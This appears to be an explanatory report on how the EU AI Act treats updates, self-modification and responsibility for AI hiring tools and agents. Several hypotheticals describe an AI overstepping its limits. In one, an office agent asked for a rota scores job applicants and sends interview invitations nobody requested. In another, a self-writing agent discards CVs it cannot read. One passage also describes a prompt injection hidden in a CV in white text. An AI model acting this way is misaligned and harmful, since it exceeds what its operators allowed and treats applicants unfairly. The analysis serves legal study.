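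*n* = (1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10))² ÷ (0.92 − 0.90)²

*n* = (0.446 + 0.253)² ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,221

The panel needs to review about 1,221 applications. If the tool is right in fewer than about 90.7% of them, the company should investigate. At 100 reviews a week, this takes about twelve weeks. A tool that updates every night would change about 85 times in that period, so the result would average many versions, and the latest could be much worse than the average.

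Detecting a smaller fall, of one percentage point, takes about 4,700 cases. Detecting the two-point fall within a particular group takes about 12,210 randomly chosen cases if one in ten applicants belongs to that group. These figures assume that the original 92% is exact. If the company had estimated it from a sample too, detecting the two-point fall among all applicants would take about 2,500 cases before release and another 2,500 after.

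The company can detect faulty updates sooner by testing each new version on a fixed set of past applications before using it. This would catch many of them, but it would not show whether the tool works for new kinds of applicants, so the company would need both methods.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The table gives the final deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

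| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; widespread infringement | 2 days |

Unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could therefore be a serious incident even if nobody was physically harmed. The two-day limit could apply if the same unlawful practice affected applicants in several countries. But the deadlines help little if the tool gets worse gradually. Rejected applicants rarely know how the tool treated others, and the company in the invented example might need three months to notice a problem, so the reporting period would start late.

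After an incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system as part of that investigation in a way that could make the cause harder to establish. This rule does not cover scheduled updates, and if a tool learns every night, the next update could destroy the evidence. The provider would therefore be wise to save a copy and pause the learning at once.

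### What deployers must do

Article 26 governs how the supermarket chain uses the tool. The chain must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and retain the logs it controls. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it used such a system on its own staff, it would have to inform them and their representatives beforehand.

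The chain must also monitor the tool and pass relevant information to the provider. If the chain has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and notify the provider or distributor and the authority. It must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. Deployers base their monitoring on the instructions, so they may not know what to look for if the provider has described possible changes badly.

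A deployer that controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Input data is what the system uses to produce an output, such as a CV. The recruiters' clicks that later retrain the tool are training data, so their quality is mainly the provider's responsibility, although the chain's staff produce them. (A deployer that makes major changes to a system can take over the provider's duties.)

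Article 27 adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment* for some deployers. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of Annex III system, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The supermarket chain does not have to do one, but a public hospital that used the same tool to hire nurses would. Before first use, the hospital would have to describe:

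- how it will use the tool;
- for how long and how often;
- who is likely to be affected;
- what specific harm they could suffer;
- how people will oversee the tool;
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer would then send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority. According to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for these assessments with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool.

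The hospital would have to update its answers if it considered that any of them had changed. For example, a new language model inside the tool might create different risks for different applicants. But the hospital would know to reassess its answers only if the provider told it about the new model or the hospital's own monitoring revealed a difference.

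## When does a change make a high-risk system legally new?

The software company can keep selling its hiring tool under the original conformity assessment until the tool undergoes a *substantial modification*. After that, the law treats the tool as a new system and the company must assess it again. The definition of a substantial modification has applied since February 2025, but it has no practical effect on hiring tools until 2 December 2027, when they first need an assessment.

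### What the definition covers

Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, sets three conditions for a substantial modification:

- the change happens after the system's release;
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

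The provider's engineers, a customer or the tool itself could make a substantial modification, although a customer who does so may take over the provider's duties.

A change can be substantial because it affects a requirement other than accuracy. An update that stopped the hiring tool from logging its scores, for example, could be substantial even if every ranking stayed the same. Schnurr sorts the relevant changes by whether they occur in the model, the software around it, safeguards such as output filters, or the organisation, as when responsibility for monitoring moves from the provider to the customer.

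The word "affected" in the definition is harder to pin down. The more sensible reading is that a change affects compliance if the old assessment no longer shows that the tool complies. Suppose an update raises the tool's accuracy from 92% to 94%. If the improvement comes from a component that nobody assessed, the old assessment might no longer show compliance. The company could argue that compliance is unaffected because the tool met the requirements before and still meets them. But if only updates that broke the rules counted, a new assessment would have little point, because a tool that breaks the rules cannot lawfully stay on sale anyway.

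Recital 128, which explains the definition, supports a broad reading. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. But almost any update *may* affect compliance, and a recital cannot override the article it explains. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should focus on new functions that create or increase risks, and on changes that significantly affect accuracy, bias, robustness or interpretability. Numerical thresholds could make the test more predictable where feasible.

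The other way to trigger a new assessment is to change the system's purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

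Extending the tool from entry-level jobs to every job the retailer advertises is a smaller change, but harder to classify. Schnurr reasons that moving from one use listed in Annex III to another is presumably substantial, but finds the law unclear on how far someone can broaden a system's purpose within a single listed use. The definition of intended purpose helps a little because it includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states. A tool assessed for entry-level jobs therefore has a narrower purpose than one assessed for recruitment in general. Vendors have a reason to describe the purpose broadly from the start, but they must then show that the tool works for all of it.

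### The older test for ordinary products

The concept comes from general EU product law. The Commission explains that law in the *Blue Guide*, a non-binding notice from 2022. As Schnurr sets out, the Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if it meets all of these criteria:

- the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
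- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased;
- someone supplies the modified product or, where relevant, puts it into service.

If a workshop fitted an electric saw with a far stronger motor than the manufacturer had planned for, and then sold it, the saw would probably be a new product. Under the Blue Guide's parallel test for software, companies may treat updates as maintenance as long as the updates do not affect compliance.

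The AI Act's test is wider than the Blue Guide's in two respects. The Blue Guide requires a changed hazard or a higher risk, but under the AI Act a change that affects compliance is enough, even if it makes the system safer. The Blue Guide's test also applies only if someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service, while Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment even if the current customer keeps using the modified system. This suits software, which companies usually change while customers are using it.

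According to the Blue Guide, when a modified product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. If regulators apply the same approach to AI, a company that replaced the language model in its hiring tool would have to test accuracy, bias and security again, but could reuse its description of how a recruiter stops the tool.

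### Changes that the provider plans in advance

The Act has two overlapping rules that let a provider avoid a new assessment by planning for a change in the initial one. Article 3(23) excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned from the definition of "substantial modification", in any kind of system. Article 43(4) exempts predetermined changes, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

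A hiring tool that adjusts itself every night in response to recruiters' clicks fits that description. Monthly retraining that engineers start by hand may not, and replacing the language model is not learning. For those changes, the company would have to rely on the exclusion in Article 3(23), whose wording, "foreseen or planned", sounds less demanding than "pre-determined" and "assessed". If that wording is read literally, the company could avoid reassessing a tool that doesn't learn in use after an update just by having mentioned the update beforehand. It would be odd for engineers' updates to face a weaker check than automatic ones, so a careful provider would meet the stricter standard for both.

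Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes, with test reports. Testing is the difficult part, because the changes have not happened yet. The company could rehearse them by retraining the tool month by month on applications from the previous two years and testing each of the 24 versions. This would show how much accuracy normally varies and whether the company's checks would catch a bad version.

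Providers can plan for customers' settings in a similar way. If a vendor tests its tool across the full range of scoring weights customers can choose and blocks settings outside that range, it can reasonably say it foresaw an HR department's adjustments.

The plan also helps customers, because Article 13 requires providers to include it in the instructions. A supermarket chain that reads "monthly retraining, accuracy never below 90%" knows what to check and can complain if the tool falls short.

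### An invented example: a hiring tool that retrains every month

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the company assesses its tool in January 2028 and finds that the tool's shortlisting decisions match those of an expert panel in 92% of cases. It also finds that, among applicants the panel considers suitable, the tool's shortlisting rate is 2 percentage points lower for those over 50 than for younger ones.

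The company then writes this plan into its documentation:

1. Each month, it retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The language model, the type of data and the jobs covered stay the same.
2. It tests each new version on 5,000 past applications that the panel has already judged and that the company never uses for training.
3. It releases the version only if accuracy is at least 90% and the gap between the age groups is at most 4 points.
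4. If a version fails, customers keep the previous one.

The table shows how four later events would compare with the plan.

| Event | Accuracy | Age gap | Within the plan? | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 91.6% | 2.4 points | Yes | No |
| Retraining that widens the gap | 92.3% | 6.0 points | No | Yes, if the company releases it |
| Replacement of the language model | 94.0% | 1.5 points | No | Probably |
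| Six retrainings, each slightly worse | 90.2% after the sixth | 3.8 points after the sixth | Yes, each time | Probably not |

The ordinary retraining is the easy case because, although accuracy has fallen a little, the company had assessed changes of this kind and the result is within both limits.

The retraining that widens the age gap makes the tool slightly more accurate overall but much worse for older applicants. If the company follows its plan, it never releases this version, so the system on the market has not changed and no legal question arises. If the company releases it anyway, it makes an unplanned change that affects compliance. It would need a new assessment before the release and would probably have trouble passing.

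The company carries out the new assessment itself. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap, so the company could write a new plan that allows a gap of up to 7 points and sign a new declaration. Nobody outside the company has to approve the new limit beforehand, although a regulator could reject the company's reasoning, and discrimination law applies whatever the plan allows.

The new language model scores better on both measures, but switching to it probably still makes the tool legally new. The company promised to keep the same model, so the change is unplanned. The old evidence on robustness and security also concerned a different model. The new one might, for instance, be more likely to follow an instruction hidden in a CV in white text, such as one to rank that applicant first. A test on old applications would not reveal this if none of them contained such an instruction.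 Schnurr does not settle whether a model swap makes a system new, because the answer depends on what was anticipated in the original assessment.

In the last case, each retraining lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and widens the gap between the age groups by the same amount, but every version passes. After six months the tool's error rate has risen from 8.0% to 9.8%, which means 360 more mistakes for every 20,000 applicants, and the gap between the age groups has almost doubled.

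### Small changes that add up

The plan in the example at least limits how far accuracy can fall, because it compares each version with a fixed floor. If it had only required each version to score within half a point of the previous one, a monthly loss of 0.3 points would pass every check, and after two years accuracy would be down to 84.8%. A plan should therefore compare each new version with the one the company originally assessed.

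A fixed floor is also imprecise, because the 5,000 test applications are only a sample. A tool that scores 90.2% on them could have a true accuracy anywhere between about 89.4% and 91.0%. To be 95% confident that the true figure is at least 90%, the company would have to require a score of about 90.7%. The fifth retraining scored 90.5%, so it would have failed under that rule. The age gap is harder to measure, because it depends on the smaller number of suitable applicants in each group.

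The law is less clear about small changes that no plan covers. Suppose the company makes six minor adjustments to the tool's written instructions over a year. None noticeably affects compliance on its own, but together they do. The definition refers to "a change", which suggests judging each adjustment separately. On that reading, a company could avoid a new assessment by splitting a large modification into small ones.

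The rest of the definition supports the opposite reading. It compares the current system with what the provider foresaw in the *initial* assessment and with the purpose assessed then. Those comparisons make most sense if "a change" means the whole difference between the assessed system and the one now in use. The sixth adjustment would then require a new assessment because it made the total change large enough. This is the better reading, since applicants are affected by the total change, but no court has settled the point.

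### How broadly may a provider describe future changes?

Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but reduces the need for reassessment later. It could also give providers too much freedom to change the system without reassessment.

An entry in the hiring tool's documentation that commits the company to monthly retraining on the same kind of data, with fixed limits, is specific enough for the company to rehearse and test. An entry reserving the right to "update the system to improve performance" should fail, because it is not a detailed description and nobody could test it. An entry allowing the company to install any newer language model that passes a set of tests is harder to judge, because it describes the checks precisely but does not specify the change itself.

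There is a good case for accepting such an entry. Applicants care how well the tool works, not which model it uses, and the company may have to switch quickly when a developer retires the old model. But the tests cover only the dangers the company anticipated, and a new model can bring others. Recital 128 also requires the provider to have assessed the changes at the time of the first assessment, which is hard to claim for a model that did not exist then. A company could reasonably plan for a minor new version of the same model, with security tests that it keeps up to date, but a plan that covers every future model is probably too broad.

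The company first judges for itself whether a change makes its system legally new, and it does not have to tell a regulator when it concludes that a change is minor. If a tool changes monthly, a market surveillance authority that checks its documents may be examining a decision made twenty versions ago. When a notified body has certified a biometric system, the provider has less freedom to interpret its own plans, because that body makes the decision.

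### When one system's update disturbs another

The earlier hospital example, in which recalibrating a surgical risk score disrupts the ward's alarms, is part of a longer chain of systems in Schnurr's paper. The ward system sets looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients to reduce false alarms for nurses. A third system uses the same risk score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a fourth uses the ward system's warnings to help allocate intensive-care beds and decide when patients can go home. An error in the ward system could therefore affect decisions about beds.

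The recalibration follows the first company's plan, so it is not a substantial modification, and nobody has modified the other three systems at all.

Article 3(23) applies to a change to a single AI system, so it does not easily cover this case. One could treat the whole chain as one system, but it would then need a provider, most obviously the hospital, which only connected products it had bought. Schnurr asks for guidance on how to locate the modification and divide the responsibility, and observes that the Act barely addresses how companies should notify each other of modifications.

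If the ward system no longer performs as documented, its provider must correct it, whether or not there has been a substantial modification. The provider could also monitor for this problem. For example, if the share of patients with a low risk score suddenly rose from 50% to 60%, the system could warn staff and return to its tighter thresholds until someone had investigated.

### Changes that the system chooses itself

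With scheduled retraining, a provider knows in advance what sort of change to expect. Changes are harder to predict when an agent writes its own tools. For example, a provider may foresee that its hiring agent will write scripts, but not that one script will discard every CV it cannot read.

Whether the company "foresaw" that script depends on how specific the foresight must be. If expecting scripts of some kind is enough, one sentence in the documentation could cover anything the agent ever does. If the company must foresee each script, the exception could never apply to a self-modifying agent. Recital 128 offers a middle reading, because it describes learning as a change in *how* a system carries out its functions. On that reading, an agent that finds a faster way to read CVs is still doing the job the company assessed, but one that starts predicting which applicants will soon resign has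 taken on a new job.

The purpose condition would often not cover that new job, because the intended purpose is whatever the provider's documents state, and the agent does not rewrite those. Schnurr raises a related problem with general-purpose assistants that drift into high-risk work without anyone deciding to use them for it. For the hiring agent, which is already high-risk, a regulator would have to rely on the other condition, that the change affects compliance. The change probably would affect compliance, because the company's risk management and tests never covered predictions about resignation.

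Self-modification also creates a timing problem. A company normally assesses a modified product before supplying it, but when an agent modifies itself in a customer's office, the unassessed version is already in use by the time anyone notices. The company can prevent this by setting limits in advance and enforcing them with software. The agent might be allowed to write scripts that convert files, while the surrounding program blocks any script that removes an applicant. Before the agent could store a script for later use, the program would run the whole tool on the company's test applications. The agent must have no access to those tests, as with the research systems described earlier.

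Some cases would remain unclear even then. A script that the agent saves and uses every day is clearly a change to the system. A script that it writes, runs once and deletes could be a temporary change, or just part of how the agent produced one answer. The definition does not settle which it is, and the answer matters for the applicants whose CVs the script threw away.

### Should the test be strict or lenient?

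Schnurr mainly worries that too strict a test would discourage improvement. Developers update AI products constantly. If every update risked a new assessment, a company might leave a known fault in place because fixing it would require too much paperwork. For example, if engineers needed a new type of data to shrink the hiring tool's age gap, a three-month delay would hurt the older applicants whom the rules are meant to protect. Schnurr therefore recommends that routine updates normally not count as substantial modifications, and points out that providers must monitor their systems anyway.

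CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. According to the paper, these members bear no responsibility for its contents, and CERRE also discussed the drafts with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. Still, all three companies update software constantly and would benefit from a lenient test, so the strength of the argument is worth checking.

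For hiring tools, the argument is weaker than it first appears. The company assesses its own product, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor. If regulators follow the Blue Guide, it can also reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold, and it can avoid most reassessments by planning well. The argument is stronger for certified biometric systems and medical devices, where an outside body may have to approve the change and the wait could be long.

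The opposite danger is that a lenient test makes the rule ineffective. If each update counts as routine, a tool could change completely over three years and keep the declaration that its provider signed at the start. Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification, and adds that the Commission should weigh the benefit against the extra burden on companies.

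In the invented example, the company might compare its current tool each year with the January 2028 version. It would find the 1.8-point loss in accuracy and the wider age gap, and would have to explain why the original assessment still held. The extra work should be modest, since the company must collect performance data anyway. Most of it would be checking what the monthly tests leave out, such as security and the quality of human oversight.

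A yearly check seems a fair condition for letting companies make routine updates freely. It would work poorly for a tool that can change radically in a week, so the interval should depend on how much a system changes as well as on how much time has passed. The Commission could recommend such a check in its guidelines, but guidelines cannot create a binding duty, so the EU would probably have to amend the Act to make the check compulsory.

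### Systems released before the rules apply

Hiring tools released before 2 December 2027 face a separate test. As explained earlier, Article 111(2) exempts them until their *design* changes significantly.

Recital 177 of the Act describes this kind of significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This is of limited help for an older tool, because a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and an older tool never had one. If the company took the definition literally, every change would count as unforeseen, and ordinary monthly retraining might end the exemption.

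The word "design" suggests a more lenient answer. If the company built the tool to retrain each month on the same kind of data, retraining is part of the design and doesn't change it. Replacing the language model is more likely to count as a significant change. A company that uses a model name pointing to the developer's latest version could therefore lose its exemption when the developer releases a new one, even if the company itself changes nothing.

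The makers of a self-modifying tool could argue that, because they designed it to rewrite its own code, no rewrite ever changes its design. The more open-ended the tool was in November 2027, the longer it might remain exempt. Regulators could answer that a design includes what a system does and which components it uses, as well as its ability to change. A company that wants to rely on the exemption should keep a complete copy of the tool from the last day before the rules began, along with test results. Without these records, the company would struggle to show how much the tool has changed since.

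### The missing guidelines

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (January 2026) reported that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists updates and modifications to systems already on the market among the planned topics. Guidance on these could help with Article 111(2).

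As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the guidelines on substantial modification had been published. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the resulting duties to later guidance. The Latvian central bank's overview, *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Latvijas Banka), lists four sets of guidelines, on banned practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on substantial modification. The high-risk document in the news in late November was the draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

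The Commission can draw on its published practical guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). That law defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act, and an earlier draft of the guidance gave examples of software updates that qualify and updates that don't. Schnurr wants similar lists for AI that both engineers and lawyers can use. Providers of hiring tools have a year left to write their plans for future changes, and they may have to start without such a list.

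## Who answers for changes made by customers, users or the system itself?

A hiring tool needs a new conformity assessment when a change makes it legally new. If the software company made the change, it must carry out the assessment as the provider. If the supermarket chain made the change, Article 25 can transfer the provider's role and all its duties to the chain. Like the other high-risk rules, Article 25 will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. It works best when a person or company has decided on the change.

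### Three ways to become the provider

The amended *Article 25*, available from the AI Act Service Desk (the Commission's help service for companies), lists three cases in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The simplest way for a customer to become the provider is to rebrand the system. If a recruitment agency buys a software company's hiring tool and sells it under its own name, the agency becomes the provider even if it changes nothing but the logo. The two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract, an option the Act mentions only for rebranding. It is unclear whether such a contract binds regulators or only the two companies.

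A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. In the earlier example, the retailer that turned a tool for ranking shop applicants into one for choosing staff for promotion would probably become the provider of the altered tool.

The last event is a change of purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk. A customer can make this change without altering the software, and the Act expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants.

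If a hiring agent rewrites its own scoring code without anyone's instruction, no third party has acted, so the software company is still the provider and must carry out any new assessment. The same should hold for a tool that learns from recruiters' clicks, because the company set up the learning. But if the company sells the tool with self-modification switched off and the supermarket's IT department switches it on against the instructions, the supermarket has arguably made the modification.

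### What the first provider still owes

After a transfer, the first provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". The vendor of the retailer's tool is still responsible for the copies other customers use. It must also help the retailer, which did not train the tool and may never have seen the full test results.

The original Act required the first provider to give "necessary information" and "reasonably expected" technical access, which left plenty to argue about. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council specified that this help includes, where relevant:

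- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the retailer, this could mean a description of the training data, a warning that the tool undervalues part-time work, and a test environment for trying it on staff records. The retailer could not simply demand the source code, because Article 25 also protects trade secrets and intellectual property.

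The Omnibus made a refusal to cooperate punishable by a fine, and Article 25 now names AI models among the supplies it covers. During the negotiations, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed on such penalties and on extending the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. The threat of a fine gives the retailer some leverage, but an investigation could take months, during which the retailer could not lawfully use its modified tool.

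The first provider may not know that it has lost the role. Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require the company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The vendor might therefore keep sending monthly updates to a tool for which the retailer is now responsible. If one of those updates was a substantial modification, the vendor would be the third party and could become the provider again. The two companies would be wise to agree in their contract to tell each other about changes in advance.

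### The opt-out, and why it may not be enough

The first provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This opt-out helps developers of general assistants and other ordinary software, but not vendors of hiring tools, which are already high-risk.

The opt-out is clumsily worded. Read literally, it cancels the whole paragraph, including the rule that the first provider stops being the provider. But the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the legislators probably meant to cancel only those duties.

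Article 25(4) is a larger difficulty because it has no opt-out. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information, access and other help the provider needs to comply. The only exemption is for free and open-source supplies other than general-purpose models. A developer that forbids high-risk use of its assistant might therefore avoid the first provider's duty to cooperate but still have to help the same customer as a supplier.

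Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that a supplier should have duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system concerning that system. A supplier's clear ban on high-risk use would be evidence that no such contract exists, but it would not protect a supplier that advertised its product for use in hiring, or that knew about the high-risk use and accepted it.

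This compromise is sensible, but the Act's text gives it little support. Under Recital 85, as reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 85*, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with high-risk providers "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation". This suggests that exceptions must come from the Act, and Article 25(4) contains none for suppliers that forbid high-risk use. A developer that wants to be safe would have to enforce its ban, for example by closing the accounts of customers who build hiring tools.

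Agents raise a further problem because they can choose their suppliers while they run. A hiring agent might use a search engine to look up an applicant's former employer. The search company does not know that its results will influence a hiring decision, and nobody has asked it to sign anything. Its service may be free to use but is usually not open-source, so the exemption does not apply. On Schnurr's reading, the search company has no duties here, which seems the only workable result. Recital 88 gives this reading some support because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The agent's provider could then keep a list of services that the agent may use, and answer for those services.

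### When a general assistant is itself high-risk

A customer can turn an assistant into a high-risk system only if it wasn't one already. Under its draft classification guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission would decide whether it was by considering everything the developer publishes or agrees with customers, including instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the assistant as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service would not change this if the developer's advertisements show recruiters using the assistant to rank candidates.

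The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It adds that many developers may find that presumption hard to overcome because they advertise their assistants for human resources and recruitment.

The draft could also limit who benefits from the new cooperation duties. An assistant's developer could either leave high-risk uses open and meet the high-risk rules itself, or clearly exclude those uses. The exclusion would probably also count as opting out of helping customers who repurpose the assistant. The improved right to documentation and test access would then mostly benefit customers who repurpose narrower products, such as a program for sorting customer emails whose maker never mentioned high-risk use.

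Companies could comment on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December. It is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

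The table shows how the draft applies to three cases. Each begins with a chat assistant that a company licenses for office work. The cases are based on Schnurr, with some invented details.

| Case | If the developer leaves high-risk uses open | If the developer clearly excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| A firm builds a CV filter on the assistant | The firm is the provider of the filter; the developer is the provider of an assistant that is already high-risk | The firm is the provider; the developer may refuse to help |
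| HR staff start to compare candidates with it | The developer is the provider; the employer is a deployer | The employer may become the provider |
| An agent starts to select applicants unasked | The developer is the provider; the employer is a deployer | Possibly nobody, until the employer notices |

### A firm builds a CV filter

A firm writes a program that sends an AI assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully worded prompt, and the assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a new purpose, even though it has changed nothing inside the assistant.

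That is fair, because the firm chose to enter the hiring business and can test its filter on real applications before anyone relies on it. Its main difficulty is getting information, since the assistant's developer may use a model from another company, as Microsoft's Copilot does with OpenAI's GPT models, and the firm has no contract with that company.

Schnurr compares two ways for the information to reach the firm. The firm could make an agreement with every company whose work ends up in the filter, as Article 25(4) seems to envisage, but it may not know who they all are. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which each company asks its direct supplier and passes on the answer. A chain is more practical, but Article 25(4) mentions only the high-risk provider and its suppliers, so one weak contract anywhere in the chain could stop the information from reaching the firm. If the model developer announces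 an update and the assistant's developer doesn't pass on the news, the firm may see its shortlists change and not know why.

Schnurr would let the firm request only the information it needs for a specific duty, and would allow more requests the more the supplied part affects the risk. The firm could ask many questions about a language model that ranks people, but very few about a program that converts file formats.

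### HR staff drift into comparing candidates

In this case, a company gives the assistant to all its employees. The HR staff still screen applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. The company never decided to introduce an AI hiring tool. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the staff's use of the assistant makes the company a provider.

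An AI tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human has the last word, as Angene (2026) explains to employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, though it may help to show that a task is merely preparatory. A plain summary of one CV could count as preparatory, but a table that scores five applicants against each other probably could not, because it evaluates people and the exemption for preparatory tasks never covers profiling.

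The company itself must also have changed the assistant's purpose, and one recruiter's experiment is hardly a company decision. A workable test would be whether the comparisons have become company practice. If the HR manager saves a standard prompt for ranking applicants and tells the team to use it, the company has done almost the same as the firm with the CV filter, except that it doesn't sell the result. The company should also count as having changed the purpose if the manager knows that staff make these comparisons every week and lets them continue.

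Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. A university could be affected too, if its teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and the sample solutions they grade against. The burden would be heavy, because an HR department can't easily write technical documentation for an assistant it didn't build, and a developer that excludes use in hiring may refuse to help. In practice the company would have to stop using the assistant for hiring or buy a tool whose provider has assessed it.

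If the developer had not ruled out high-risk uses, the same HR department would be only a deployer, with far lighter duties. Its legal position therefore depends on advertising and contract terms that the recruiters may never have read.

### An agent takes on a task that nobody assigned

Suppose the developer upgrades the assistant so that it can plan, use other programs and act across the company's systems. A shop manager, expecting a rota, asks it to make sure there are enough staff for December. The assistant finds job applications in a shared mailbox, scores them and invites the top ten applicants to interviews. The developer's documents clearly exclude using it for hiring.

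None of the three events in Article 25 has clearly happened. Nobody has rebranded the agent. It was not high-risk, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply, and neither the manager nor the company meant to give it a new purpose. Its later behaviour doesn't change its class either, because under the European Commission's draft the provider assesses the intended use before release. The other applicants have been through an AI selection process, but the high-risk rules did not require anyone to test it for bias or tell them about it.

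Schnurr concludes that the rule on new purposes is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. In an earlier paper, the think tank CERRE (2025) argued that agentic AI does not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk system and general-purpose model, and that much of the risk now depends on how people deploy it.

The duty to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse applies only to providers of systems that are already high-risk. A developer can foresee that an office agent with access to a mailbox full of CVs will read them, but this does not by itself make the agent high-risk, because the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose. The Commission's draft partly closes this gap by treating foreseeable uses as intended unless the developer has excluded them. A developer can still avoid the high-risk class by excluding such uses in careful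 and consistent wording, even if its agent ignores the exclusion.

Another reply, that the employer has to supervise the agent, only partly closes the gap, because the deployer's specific duties of oversight and monitoring, like the duty to foresee misuse, apply only to high-risk systems. If the manager discovers the interview invitations and decides to let the agent carry on, the company has deliberately adopted a new purpose and should count as the provider. This limits the gap to the time before discovery, but it also gives employers a reason not to look too closely, and it comes too late for applicants the agent has already passed over.

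One could even argue that the employer chose the purpose at the start, when it gave the agent a broad goal, access to the mailbox and permission to send invitations. That argument is persuasive if the company connected the agent to its recruitment software, but much less so if someone once forwarded a few CVs to a shared mailbox. A rule that made every such employer a provider would require a full conformity assessment even from companies that only wanted a rota.

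The draft does address agents that work together. Suppose one agent extracts skills from CVs, another scores them and a third sends the invitations. If their joint output materially influences who gets an interview, the Commission would classify them as a single system, even if one of them would be exempt on its own. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system. The principle applies only where the agents' linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose", so it does not cover cases where nobody intended such a purpose. It also does not settle who the provider of the combined system is. If the supermarket connected three vendors' agents to screen applicants, the supermarket would be the natural choice.

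The objection to Article 25 therefore holds only for general-purpose agents whose developers have properly excluded high-risk uses, which is a fairly narrow group. A hiring agent that changes itself already has a provider, and so does an agent that its developer sells for any kind of work. But the group could grow quickly, because the Commission's draft gives developers a strong reason to write such exclusions.

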